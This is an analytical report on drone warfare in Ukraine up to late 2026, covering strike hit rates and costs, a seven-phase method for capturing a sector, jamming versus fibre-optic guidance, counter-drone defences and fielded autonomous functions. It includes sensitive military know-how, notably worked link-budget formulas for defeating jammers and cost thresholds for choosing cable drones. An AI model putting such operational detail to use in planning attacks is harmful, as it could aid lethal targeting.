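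The best figures for 2026 are about missions. Ukrainian unmanned units flew nearly 357,000 combat missions in April 2026 and hit over 160,700 verified targets, according to UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*. That is 45 targets for every 100 missions, and the March figures give almost the same ratio. This ratio can't be reliably compared with Jajcay's 43 per cent or the 34 per cent for 2025, because a "mission" may be a scouting flight or a supply run. If many were, attack drones hit more than 45 per cent of the time, but if heavy bombers often hit several targets in one mission, the rate for single-use drones was lower. The figures establish only that the number of targets hit had nearly doubled in a year.

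Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели. Цели украинской кампании middle strikes*, a report on an operation by one centre of the Unmanned Systems Forces, gives a much higher figure for mid-range drones, with 86 per cent reaching their target. In August 2025, the units Watling spoke to thought that few such drones got through and that the enemy shot them down easily.

Both accounts could be accurate for the periods they describe. The Centre for Information Resilience, which tracks attacks from public footage, counted nearly 80 Russian air-defence and electronic warfare systems targeted in March and April 2026, a 300 per cent increase, according to the Kyiv Independent. With fewer air defences in the way, more drones would reach their targets. However, a drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it, and one centre is a small part of the army.

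These drones also made up a tiny share of the total. Syrskyi counted nearly 350 strikes at 30 to 120 kilometres in March 2026, out of more than 150,000 targets hit, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel* (2026). Even if nearly all of these drones reached their targets, they would barely change the average success rate of Ukraine's drones.

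### What a hit achieves

Jajcay's strongest complaint was that most of his team's missions were second strikes on targets that a mortar or a drone-dropped bomb had already hit. The team did something only an FPV drone could do in less than 10 per cent of its missions. If other teams worked the same way, many of the 819,737 hits of 2025 fell on men and vehicles that were already out of action.

He also compared the costs of FPV drones and mortars. One FPV sortie used about 500 dollars' worth of equipment, so at a 43 per cent hit rate each hit cost about 1,160 dollars. A mortar shell cost less than 100 dollars, so a mortar crew could fire at least eleven shells for the price of one FPV hit. The crew could also fire within five minutes of a request, while his team needed about fifteen. He could not recall a target beyond the range of mortars.

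This comparison leaves out the danger to the mortar crew. Watling found that by August 2025 Ukrainian gun and mortar crews fired from dug-in positions under mesh, checked for drones overhead before firing, and rarely fired more than ten rounds at a time. A mortar crew that has to wait for drones to leave takes longer than Jajcay's five minutes, and an FPV pilot can sit several kilometres farther back. Jajcay also blamed some of the waste on his commanders, who used the drones they had whether or not another weapon would do.

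Senior officers in drone regiments similarly admitted to Watling that Ukraine used FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacked other weapons, and said that a better mix would get much more out of them. The low hit rate is thus partly due to shortage, since an army with plenty of shells would not send a drone through heavy jamming at a target that a howitzer could reach.

Watling reports that suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. He watched a platoon that had been using four captured Russian tanks for more than a year. Its crews expected two to twelve hits per operation and regularly replaced the added armour, and the tanks were still in good condition.

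At the illustrative rate of 3.7 drones per hit, 10 to 15 hits would take 37 to 56 drones, costing 13,000 to 20,000 dollars at 350 dollars each. That is very little to spend on attacking a tank. Time is the bigger problem, because one team flying fifteen-minute sorties would need 9 to 14 hours. Several teams flying at once would crowd the same few radio frequencies, and Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency.

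Tanks are still vulnerable. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance found 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the entire front, compared with 470 on the southern part alone in May 2023. Even a tank that survives twelve hits needs repairs afterwards, and Ukrainian commanders told Watling that they struggled to justify risking vehicles that were slow to repair. His observations may also understate the danger, because the platoon he watched had not lost its tanks.

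Repairable damage also distorts the official figures. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as publicly claimed, because many of the guns had only been damaged and later returned to service. This error is much larger than the one suggested by Ukraine's two counts of Russian ground robots.

### Taking a sector in seven phases

Ukrainian officers described to Watling how they capture a sector of the front, and he combined their accounts into seven phases. The phases together usually last five to ten days and have not become official doctrine. The sector is a contested zone about 15 kilometres across where both sides have troops. The officers call the area behind it the middle battle area, which is up to about 30 kilometres deep and from which the enemy's guns and drones can strike into the zone.

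1. **Survey.** The attackers destroy enemy scout drones and overwhelm the air defences. Their own scouts then search the middle battle area for guns, jammers, supply routes and drone crews.
2. **Isolate.** Drones destroy lightly protected targets behind the sector, and laser-guided shells destroy the well-protected ones. Heavy bomber drones mine the roads, and FPV drones attack whatever still uses them. Some supplies may get through, as long as each delivery costs the enemy at least as much as it brings.
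3. **Degrade.** FPV and bomber drones attack command posts, ammunition stores and fighting positions inside the sector.
4. **Fix.** FPV drones stay over the defenders so that they cannot change position.
5. **Suppress.** Artillery, jammers and ground robots with guns keep the defenders' heads down, while drones go after the enemy's supporting weapons farther back.
6. **Close and destroy.** Tanks and armoured carriers bring up infantry, who clear the trenches with grenades.
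7. **Consolidate.** Fresh infantry relieves the assault troops and digs new positions, supplied by drones and ground robots.

The first three phases take one or two days each, and an attack can stop at any point if conditions are poor. Drones do most of the work up to the fourth phase, though some of their useful flights would count as failures in a hit rate. Many of the FPV drones sent to pin down the defenders have no target and are flown because soldiers who hear them stay under cover. Mid-range drones aimed at valuable targets can be useful even if they are shot down, because the air defences reveal their positions and use up missiles.

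In the fifth phase the attackers choose conditions that are bad for drones. They jam radio links to blind the defenders, which also disrupts their own FPV drones. If possible they attack in bad weather and at the hour when thermal cameras work least well. Ordinary artillery does not need a radio link or a clear sky, and its crews have already aimed at the enemy positions. For a few hours the attack relies on unguided shells and people in armoured vehicles. An all-drone force would have to fly in those conditions or give up the assault.

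Jajcay's team could not fly in wind, rain, snow or fog, and few of its drones had night vision, though winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. Its own army's jammers sometimes grounded the team for hours. Infantrymen also switched on portable jammers whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Watling found that units had to coordinate jamming and radio use down to platoon level, and that attacks could fail when they did not.

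Drone units can work around some of the effects of bad weather. One of Molloy's interviewees, P33, stressed mine-laying, because drones can block an approach before the weather worsens and the mines stay there through the fog. Bad weather does not guarantee a successful attack, as Russia's armoured assaults of November 2026 showed.

A second weakness of drones is against hard targets. Most cannot carry enough explosive to reliably destroy a well-built bunker, and Watling explains that one big enough to do so would be expensive and easier to shoot down. That trade-off had begun to change by May 2026. According to Kyiv Independent, the Ukrainian FP-2, a mid-range strike drone, carries a 107-kilogram warhead, enough to disable any Russian armoured vehicle. During a visit to command centres near the front, Germany's defence minister saw footage of FP-2s destroying Russian air-defence systems.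 But vehicles and radars are easier to destroy than concrete, so Watling's point may still hold for bunkers.

The accounts disagree most about trenches and cellars. Watling writes that troops can easily protect a position from FPV drones, while Molloy's P13 says that because of fibre-optic drones, soldiers no longer have the shelters where they used to get some rest. They probably disagree partly because Watling was writing about FPV drones in general and P13 about those with a cable. They are also describing different tasks. A drone can kill the men in a cellar, but someone still has to check that the cellar is empty, occupy it and stop the enemy from coming back.

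Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, drew the same conclusion in November 2025 from the fighting around Pokrovsk, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). He thought drones had added to tanks, artillery and infantry but had not replaced them. Infantry have also had to adapt to drones. In the seven-person section that Watling describes, two soldiers watch the sky whenever the group moves.

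Most of the people involved in an attack never enter the trench. Watling estimates that an attacking company of infantry and armour now needs roughly a battalion of supporting troops, including gunners, drone crews, jamming specialists and engineers. Unmanned weapons have taken over many of the dangerous jobs at the front, but the planning, repair and coordination behind them still require many people.

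RUSI's 2025 commentary warned NATO against replacing traditional firepower with drones, noting that Ukraine led the world in using them and was still losing men and ground. Events in 2026 have weakened this argument, because Russia's advance almost stopped while Ukraine's drone force grew. But Ukraine still had its artillery and infantry, so the year did not test whether drones alone could have stopped the advance.

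### What successful units cannot show

Sources in Watling's study said that attackers lost about 5 per cent of their force in good terrain and 10 per cent in bad when they succeeded using the new methods, and up to 50 per cent when they failed without them. According to a footnote, the figures come from two commanders who developed the methods, and Watling acknowledges that the sample is small.

A larger problem is that the comparison sets successful attacks that used the method against failed attacks that didn't. Failed attacks usually bring heavier losses than successful ones whatever the method, so some of the gap would exist even if the seven phases made no difference. A fair test would compare all attacks of each kind, including those that commanders called off halfway. The method may well reduce losses, but these numbers can't show by how much.

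Good units also differ from ordinary ones in ways that have little to do with tactics. They train more, often get better equipment and can wait for suitable conditions. Watling writes that many units lack the training or resources to fight this way. Results are also uneven. The Unmanned Systems Forces, with 2.5 per cent of the army's personnel, account for 35 per cent of the targets it hits, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. That comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, because the army's personnel include cooks, truck drivers and others who don't fly drones. Even so, a researcher who visits mainly drone regiments will hear about drone operations that are better run than those of most brigades.

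Soldiers who volunteer for interviews also differ from those who don't, and interviews leave out pilots who have died and teams that have disbanded. Some of Molloy's interviewees work for companies that make the weapons they discuss, and because she kept them all anonymous, readers often can't tell how much of a claim is experience and how much is salesmanship. Jajcay may be biased against the technology. He wrote that he had arrived excited by it and left somewhat disillusioned, and someone writing an article with a title like his has little reason to dwell on the missions that went well.

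Pilots are also poor witnesses to what happens after the explosion. They know better than anyone when a drone lost its signal, but their video ends on impact, and only another drone or a soldier on the ground can see whether the target was destroyed. These accounts also include almost nothing from the Russian side. Watling reconstructed Russian tactics from drone footage, intercepted emissions and conversations with Ukrainian staffs. These sources can show where Russian soldiers went but reveal little about what Russian crews thought was working.

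Another weakness of Jajcay's account is its age. He described unencrypted analogue radio links, which other units were already replacing with digital ones, so his 31 per cent figure for jamming losses should not be applied to 2026 without new data. The limits set by darkness, weather and the weight of explosives change more slowly.

Operation Vivaldi, a year after Watling's fieldwork, is a partial check on the phases he identified. It followed much the same order, on a much larger scale than the battalion attacks he described. But an elite corps carried it out, so it also doesn't show what an average brigade could do with the same plan.

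## The contest between jamming and guidance

Jamming attacks the weakest part of a remotely piloted weapon, the radio link to its pilot. It needs no ammunition, and one transmitter can bring down several drones at once. Jajcay's team lost nearly a third of its sorties to Russian jammers. Both armies have spent the war improving their jammers and looking for ways to avoid the enemy's. Jamming has made each successful drone attack more expensive but has not stopped the attacks, and every method of avoiding it has had its own weakness.

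### Why the link fails near the target

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far from the transmitter gets a quarter of the power. A drone attacking a target flies away from its pilot and towards any jammer protecting the target, so the pilot's signal gets weaker relative to the jammer's as the drone approaches.

Call the effective power of each transmitter P (its output multiplied by how tightly its antenna focuses the beam) and its distance from the drone d. The link holds while

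(P_pilot / P_jammer) × (d_jammer / d_pilot)² > m,

where m is the margin by which the pilot's signal must exceed the jammer's. Suppose that the pilot has ten times the jammer's effective power, the drone is 10 km from the pilot and m is one. The two signals are equal when 10 × (d_jammer / 10)² = 1, which gives a distance of 10 / √10, or about 3.2 km, from the jammer. Any closer and the pilot loses control.

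On a straight flight towards a jammer 13.2 km away, this pilot would lose the drone with about a quarter of the distance left, and that fraction is the same at any range. This assumes the link holds until the jammer's signal is as strong as the pilot's, which is generous to the pilot. If the link requires a pilot signal ten times as strong as the jammer's, it fails 10 km from the jammer, halfway through a 20 km flight.

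A pilot must quadruple the transmitter's power to halve the distance from the jammer at which the link fails. A stronger transmitter is also easier to find. Molloy writes that crews separate their antennas and ground station from the operator because the enemy can locate and strike whatever transmits.

The calculation covers only the pilot's commands. The drone sends video back to the pilot, so a jammer has to overpower that signal at the pilot's antenna, which may be many kilometres from the target.

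Terrain usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Hills, buildings and trees block the straight line between pilot and drone, and a drone diving at a truck drops behind them just as it comes into plain view of a jammer on the truck's roof. When a drone flies low over flat ground, the signal reflected off the ground largely cancels the direct one, so power falls with roughly the fourth power of distance. If the pilot's and the jammer's signals both weakened this way, and their antennas were the same height, the drone in the example would lose its link 5.6 km from the jammer instead of 3.2 km. But a ridge can help the attacker if it stands between the drone and the jammer.

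Pilots respond to jamming by using a second drone as a relay. In the square-law example, a relay 3 km behind the strike drone, as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, would keep the link working until the strike drone was about 950 metres from the jammer. Relays also extend range. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, could fly up to 50 km by the summer of 2025, compared with 5 to 15 km for an average FPV drone.

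### From two bands to many

In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so a jammer that covered both could stop most attacking drones. During 2024 and 2025 drone makers expanded to frequencies as low as 300–400 megahertz and as high as 1,200. Molloy writes that jammer makers then needed far more transmitters to cover the same stretch of front.

The formula shows why. A jammer that has to spread the same power over ten times as much spectrum puts only a tenth of it on any one channel. This helps the pilot as much as a tenfold increase in signal power, and in the idealised case the drone can get within 1 km of the jammer instead of 3.2 km.

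Frequency hopping uses the same effect. The pilot's radio and the drone's receiver switch channels many times a second in a pattern they both store, so an enemy who doesn't know the pattern has to jam every channel or chase the signal. Hopping came with the move from analogue to digital video, which also stopped outsiders from watching the feed. One of Molloy's interviewees, P33, recalled that anyone with a portable receiver could tune in to an analogue drone's video and see which target it was heading for.

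Armies then needed wide-band jammers, which are heavier and use more power, and never had enough of them. By August 2025 Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, had concluded that jammers on Ukrainian trucks were becoming less effective because Russian drones used so many frequencies. He also said that Ukraine had too few stationary jammers to protect its rear areas to a depth of 30 to 40 km.

Molloy reports that a growing number of drones avoided military radio by carrying SIM cards from Ukrainian mobile networks such as Kyivstar, which let operators correct the flight over the mobile internet. Ukraine can block that link only by disrupting a network its own people use. Other drones had terminal guidance, software that could finish the attack after the link failed. The change with the largest effect on the front was steering drones by cable instead of radio.

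### What cable changed

Soldiers had known wire-guided missiles for decades, but the price of cable had kept it off drones. In 2022 Molloy's manufacturer found cable too expensive at 2,000 dollars a kilometre. By early 2026 fibre cost about 4 dollars a kilometre.

Molloy writes that Ukrainians copied the first Russian fiber-optic drones within a week of Beskrestnov's report in March 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* dates the first sighting of the Knyaz Vandal, the best-known Russian model, to August 2024.

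Besides defeating jammers, cable keeps the link working behind hills and the picture sharp until impact. Soldiers' portable detectors, which pick up radio transmissions, also miss cable drones. Crews can land a cable drone beside a road or on a roof, switch it to a low-power mode and wait for a vehicle. A Russian standby module lets the drone wait for several weeks, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

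Cable drones also made ordinary radio drones more useful. Russian crews used cable drones to destroy jammers and then sent in radio drones, and P13, another of Molloy's interviewees, described the same sequence. An army with cable drones can also jam at full power without cutting off all its own drones. Jamming their own drones had been a problem in the Ukrainian assaults Watling studied. Russian units reportedly attacked Ukrainian armour with cable drones while jamming Ukrainian drones. A small share of cable drones can therefore make the others much more effective.

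### Kursk and the supply roads

The cable drone's first large test came in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024. Their whole force depended on one road, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes a Ukrainian medic who recalls that drones watched every route and that the army's logistics "just collapsed". Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio that Vlad Sutea, who analyses public footage for a private firm, calls unprecedented. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

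Some of Sutea's evidence for the importance of cable drones comes from strike videos published by Russian war bloggers, who had good reason to show off a new weapon. He says only that the drones contributed to the loss ratio. The Institute for the Study of War also gives a significant role to Rubikon, a Russian drone centre that sent units with cable drones to Kursk in early 2025. But a force with one supply road is vulnerable to almost any weapon that can reach the road, and Sutea describes the bottleneck as an ideal place to try out a new weapon. Kursk is therefore better evidence of what cable drones can do to a nearly surrounded force than of what they can do on a front with many roads.

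Russia moved some Rubikon units to eastern Ukraine in the spring and summer of 2025, and pressure on roads grew afterwards. The kill zone extended 500 metres to 2 km from the front in 2024, according to some Ukrainian sources, and at least 10 km by August 2025. Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day on the road through Rodynske, near Pokrovsk, and Ukrainian soldiers carried in supplies on foot. Near Dobropillya, some walked up to 14 km to the front line. Cable drones could also attack in the Serebryanske forest near Lyman, where Ukrainian drivers had felt safe because trees blocked radio links.

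Reports from that summer often credit cable drones with attacks beyond their range. On 16 July 2025 the Ukrainian government closed parts of the Dobropillia–Lyman highway to civilians because of FPV attacks. The highway runs 25 to 54 km from the front, but Russian cable drones then reached only about 20 km, so much of the damage there must have come from radio-controlled drones working through relays, or from larger drones such as the Lancet. Vadym Filashkin, the governor of the Donetsk region, named both kinds as threats to the highway. He singled out cable drones on the roads into Pokrovsk, Myrnohrad and Kostyantynivka, which were closer to the front.

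### Range and numbers

The range of cable drones grew quickly. The figures below mix the ranges most crews could achieve with those the best could achieve, and some are spool lengths, which overstate range because a cable never lies perfectly straight. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives the figure for ordinary Ukrainian units, and Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv oblast* (2026) gives one drone operator's account of the Russian spools he faced.

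| Date | Range or cable length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2025, Russian drones | about 7 km | Institute for the Study of War |
| Summer 2025, Russian drones | about 20 km | Institute for the Study of War |
| January 2026, most Ukrainian units | 15–25 km | Ukrainska Pravda |
| February 2026, one leading Ukrainian unit | about 40 km | Sutea |
| May 2026, Russian spools near Kharkiv | 50 km | Gwara Media |
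| Mid-2026, longest reported Russian range | 65 km | Molloy |

The share of drones that use cable is harder to establish. In January 2026 Serhii Melnyk, an analyst at a Ukrainian military centre, told Ukrainska Pravda that it was no more than 15 per cent along the whole front. Procurement figures support his estimate. Ukraine's army received 374,000 cable drones through state contracts in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about 16 per cent of the 2.4 million drones that Molloy's monthly estimate implies for the year, but it excludes cable drones that units bought themselves.

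Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that cable drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The Guard includes some of the country's best-equipped corps, so the army as a whole probably used a smaller share. State deliveries of cable drones also grew. In under four months of 2026 they reached some 344,000, or 92 per cent of the 2025 total. At that pace they would pass a million over the year, about a third of the three million FPV drones that Ukraine planned to build. Units' own purchases would raise the share, perhaps by a lot. An officer in the Guard's Khartiia corps said in January that direct state supply met about a third of the demand for cable drones.

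Estimates of how many Russian drones use cable come from the Ukrainians they attack. Serhii Lavrentiev, the operator quoted by Gwara Media, said that 90 per cent of Russian attack drones in his part of the Kharkiv region used cable in 2026. A pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians had almost completely switched to cable. Both estimates are probably too high, because Ukrainian jamming stops many radio drones before they reach anyone, so cable drones account for more of the hits. Beskrestnov, who follows the whole front, still thought in the summer of 2025 that most Russian drones used radio.

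### The price of a cable

A spool of cable weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves the drone less capacity for explosives or batteries. Beskrestnov put the warhead of the longer-range models at 1.5 to 3 kg, enough to stop a car and injure the people inside. The extra weight also makes the drone less agile, which adds to the difficulty of flying in woods, where the cable can snag.

The cable also has to unwind perfectly. Drones use fibre without the sheath that protects an internet cable, and a single kink or overtightened turn can ruin the spool. Ukrainian firms had to work out almost from scratch how to wind it, mostly on home-made machines, and a momentary power cut could spoil a whole batch, while Russia bought ready-wound spools from China. Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda of drones that crashed for no obvious reason, and one crew commander said his vehicle had made three or four runs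 under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

Fiber-optic drones leave their cable where it falls. In Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*, the commander of the National Guard compares the threads over trees and fields along Russian drone routes to a spider's web. According to P33, threads around Pokrovsk tangled in the running gear of vehicles, which could drive 100 metres and then stop. Each thread also runs back to the drone's launch point, so in principle an enemy could follow it there. Tracing one thread through a field full of old ones would be slow, though, and would mean crossing the kill zone.

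The price of optical fibre rose from about 4 to nearly 30 dollars a kilometre during 2026 because builders of AI data centres were also buying it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UA.NEWS's *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). The founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries said that the cable for a 30 km drone could now cost nearly 1,000 dollars, about three times as much as an FPV drone with a radio link.

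Whether cable is worth this depends on how many radio links the enemy breaks. Let c be the price of a radio drone, f the price of the fibre, and L the share of radio links that survive. If the two kinds of drone are otherwise equally likely to succeed and the cable never breaks, cable gives a cheaper hit when

L < c / (c + f).

If c is 350 dollars and 30 km of fibre costs 120 dollars, the old price, cable is cheaper when fewer than 74 per cent of radio links survive. At most 63 per cent survived in Jajcay's sector, so cable would have been cheaper there. With fibre at 1,000 dollars the threshold drops to 26 per cent, and on those figures radio would have been cheaper for Jajcay's team, even with the lost links.

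The comparison ignores the crew's time and the danger to them, as well as the cellars and woods that a radio drone can't enter. But it shows that jamming raises the enemy's costs even when it doesn't stop any attacks. At a link survival rate of 63 per cent, a pilot needs about 1.6 radio drones to do what one would do without jamming. Switching to cable avoids the jamming but adds the price of the fibre. If an army scrapped its jammers because the enemy had moved to cable, the enemy could go back to 350-dollar radio drones.

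Russia can bear the price more easily because it buys in bulk directly from Chinese suppliers, while Ukrainian firms go through hundreds of companies and intermediaries. Figures for the fibre market are shaky. Huatai Securities, a Chinese investment bank, estimated that drone makers could need 146 million km of fibre in 2026. That is enough for 22 km on each of the 6.5 million FPV drones that the two countries planned to build, though many of them still fly by radio. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports that Russia imported 328,000 miles in August 2025 and 37 million miles over that whole year, but twelve months at the August rate would total only about 4 million miles.

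Some Ukrainian manufacturers have responded by going back to wireless control or fitting Starlink terminals, which cost about 300 dollars. A satellite link resists jamming from a truck fairly well because the drone's antenna points at the sky. But the link depends on one American company, which switched off Russian units' terminals in February 2026.

### Nets, shotguns and interceptors

To stop a cable drone, the defender has to detect it and then hit it or cut its cable. Because it gives off no radio signal to detect, soldiers rely on eyes, ears and radar. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s mobile radars outwit Russia’s jam-proof fiber-optic drones in latest interception*, the commander of the Ukrainian drone unit Madiar's Birds said his soldiers had begun using a small mobile radar to find these drones. But radar has trouble detecting anything close to the ground. RUSI's *Unshackling Training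 with Drones in the Army* says wire-guided drones can fly low among the radar echoes from the terrain and wait in long grass or behind windows for vehicles to pass.

Since 2025, Ukraine has hung nets over roads behind the front, including the Dobropillia–Lyman highway. A net stops a drone or sets off its warhead before it reaches a vehicle. Russian pilots learned to use some drones to tear holes for others to fly through, and to have drones wait near the exits where trucks have to come out.

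Soldiers told researchers in 2025 that small arms were the only countermeasure that worked well against cable drones, and that small arms were becoming less effective as the number of drones grew. P6, a Ukrainian interviewed by Molloy, said that hitting a drone flying at 60 km an hour with an assault rifle from 300 metres was nearly impossible, so troops wanted hunting shotguns. A shotgun is effective to perhaps 50 metres, which a drone at that speed covers in three seconds. If two drones arrive at once, the soldier may have time to shoot at only one.

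Interceptor drones reach farther. The Shrike, a small Ukrainian model, cost 300 to 500 dollars in 2025 and could attack both reconnaissance and strike drones. Destroying reconnaissance drones also reduces strikes, because FPV crews depend on them to find targets. The National Guard said in autumn 2026 that its interceptor crews had destroyed 3,019 Russian "Krylo" reconnaissance drones since January, in addition to the larger drones that Russia sends at cities (UA.NEWS, *National Guard troops have intercepted nearly 4,000 Russian drones*, 2026). Each interceptor still needs a pilot, and usually a radio link that the enemy can jam.

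Inventors are also looking for ways to cut the cable. The Ukrainian design bureau Logika has built a barrier called Chaharnyk that recognises a drone by the sound of its motors and propellers and swings out hooks to catch it and cut the cable. UNN's *In Ukraine, the "Chahar" barrier was created* (2026) reports its makers' claim that it reacts in one second and has a 95 per cent chance of cutting the cable after contact. The 95 per cent figure excludes drones that the microphones miss or the hooks don't touch. One set protects up to 100 metres, so it suits a command post or a gun position, while covering the 1,200 km front would take at least 12,000 sets.

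None of these defences works everywhere, but each raises the number of drones an attacker needs for a hit. They also require people to hang and repair the nets, watch the sky and fly the interceptors in an area where any movement is dangerous.

### How long an advantage lasts

Writers on the war often say that a new technology has about six weeks before the enemy adapts. The number goes back to RUSI researcher Nick Reynolds, who described "maybe a six week learning cycle on the battlefield" to Reuters in March 2024, as recorded in RUSI's *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race* (2024). CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* omits the "maybe", so the estimate reads like a measurement. Reynolds visited the front often, but his estimate was an informed guess about a particular moment.

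Matlack and Gill write in *Teaching Humans in the Loop* that an unmanned system built today will be vulnerable to new jamming and countermeasures within six months. Molloy estimates that a major modification to long-range drones takes four to six weeks. The first figure is about how long a design stays effective, and the second is about how long it takes to change one. A designer may need six weeks to modify a drone, while the old version stays useful for months in sectors where the enemy hasn't yet adapted to it.

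The history of cable drones gives a longer timescale than either. According to Molloy, Ukrainians copied the first Russian model in a week, but supplying the front took much longer. Russia fielded cable drones in quantity about five months after Beskrestnov's first report. In January 2026, 22 months after that report, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that his army was still "catching up". The delay came from winding machines, fibre supply, ground stations that didn't work with each other's drones, and contracts, none of which new software could fix.

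The cable-guided Molniya took a similar course. Russian sources published the first footage of one striking a target in September 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In November 2026, Beskrestnov said that Russia had stepped up their use in several areas, after early attempts had failed to spread widely. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that they flew at about 50 metres and reached up to 30 km.

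Reynolds's six-week figure therefore fits some changes much better than others. A new frequency or jammer setting can spread through a unit in days, and the other side can counter it just as fast. An advantage lasts much longer if it depends on a factory or a foreign supplier, or if it can only be countered physically. More than two and a half years after cable drones appeared at the front, no jammer could break their link, and both armies still relied on nets, guns and other drones to stop them.

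## Autonomous functions observed in combat

A control cable protects a drone from jamming and keeps the pilot in control until impact. The alternative is software that takes over part of the pilot's job when the radio link fails, which both armies use in combat. Under US military policy, Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous only if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

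Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, studied these functions separately in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American arms makers, and wrote eleven case studies of particular systems. She concluded that software had taken over parts of missions but that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. The arms makers had products to sell, and Ukrainian officials declined to discuss some systems, so her study is more reliable on how the technology works than on how well it performs.

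| Function | What the software does | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Works out the drone's position from camera images and stored maps | Fielded on long-range drones by both sides |
| Terminal guidance | Flies the last stretch to a target that a person has marked | In daily use on both sides |
| Target recognition | Finds and labels vehicles, people or buildings in the video | In use, mostly to help pilots |
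| Target selection without a person | Picks what to hit after launch, from a category it has learned | Combat trials by both sides |
| Coordination among several drones | Divides up targets and timing within a group | Small groups, with a person choosing the target |

### Navigation without satellite signals

Satellite positioning signals are so weak at ground level that a modest jammer can drown them out. Ukrainian long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. An industry representative told Bondar that some navigate it with an onboard computer that compares what the drone's sensors see with stored satellite and terrain data. Ukrainian officials would not comment on the technology.

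A maker quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* described a simpler version, in which a lost drone recognises a landmark such as a crossroads, updates its position, and either returns home or flies on until it picks up satellite signals again.

The American firm Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine in 2024, first against seven jammers on a range and then in combat. Ukrainian forces launched it about 40 km behind the front and flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian Buk air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. The combat flight is more informative than a range test, although Bondar got the account from Shield AI, whose engineers supported the mission.

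Investigators who opened the onboard computers of Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 found stored terrain images for navigation, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that it now has cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites too.

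Ground navigation is less advanced. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to work on it. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2 December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tested AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission. The headline calls this a world first, which is hard to check because both armies keep such trials quiet.

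### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears on screen, puts a cursor on it and flips a switch. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it, with or without a radio link.

C. J. Chivers described one such attack in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), after visiting arms makers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months. A Russian drone team had apparently moved into warehouses at Borysivka, near the Russian border. Jammers had stopped another Ukrainian pilot's two attempts to hit the place with ordinary FPV drones. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's drone venture. He and his navigator checked the building against a digital map, and Lipa handed control to the drone. It lost its link to them during its dive but kept going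 and exploded against an outside wall while another drone filmed it.

The video shows that the software finished the attack alone, but not that the attack killed anyone. Chivers wrote that it was unclear whether any Russians were hurt. Later accounts are less cautious. Calibre Defence's *Bumblebee drone to bolster US counter-UAS capabilities* describes the drones as targeting Russian soldiers in a building, and Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* presents the ability to strike through heavy jamming as a general property of the weapon. One success after two failures is a small sample for such a general claim. According to Janes, the US Army ordered a newer Bumblebee in January 2026 for use against other drones.

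Terminal guidance had improved by then. The Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics makes a module called Underdog that fits onto other companies' drones. Early versions could steer a drone over the last 400 metres of its flight, and by the summer of 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. The company had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year, equal to about 2 per cent of the 2.4 million drones that Ukraine probably used in 2025. Chivers wrote that drones under full human control still caused most battlefield wounds.

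Pilots value the software for hitting distant targets as well as for operating when signals are jammed. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters that without the software, his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*, 2025).

Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). It did not publish the January figure. If that figure was 200, the new monthly total of 2,000 would equal about 1 per cent of the verified drone strikes in June, and if it was 2,000, the new total of 20,000 would equal about 10 per cent.

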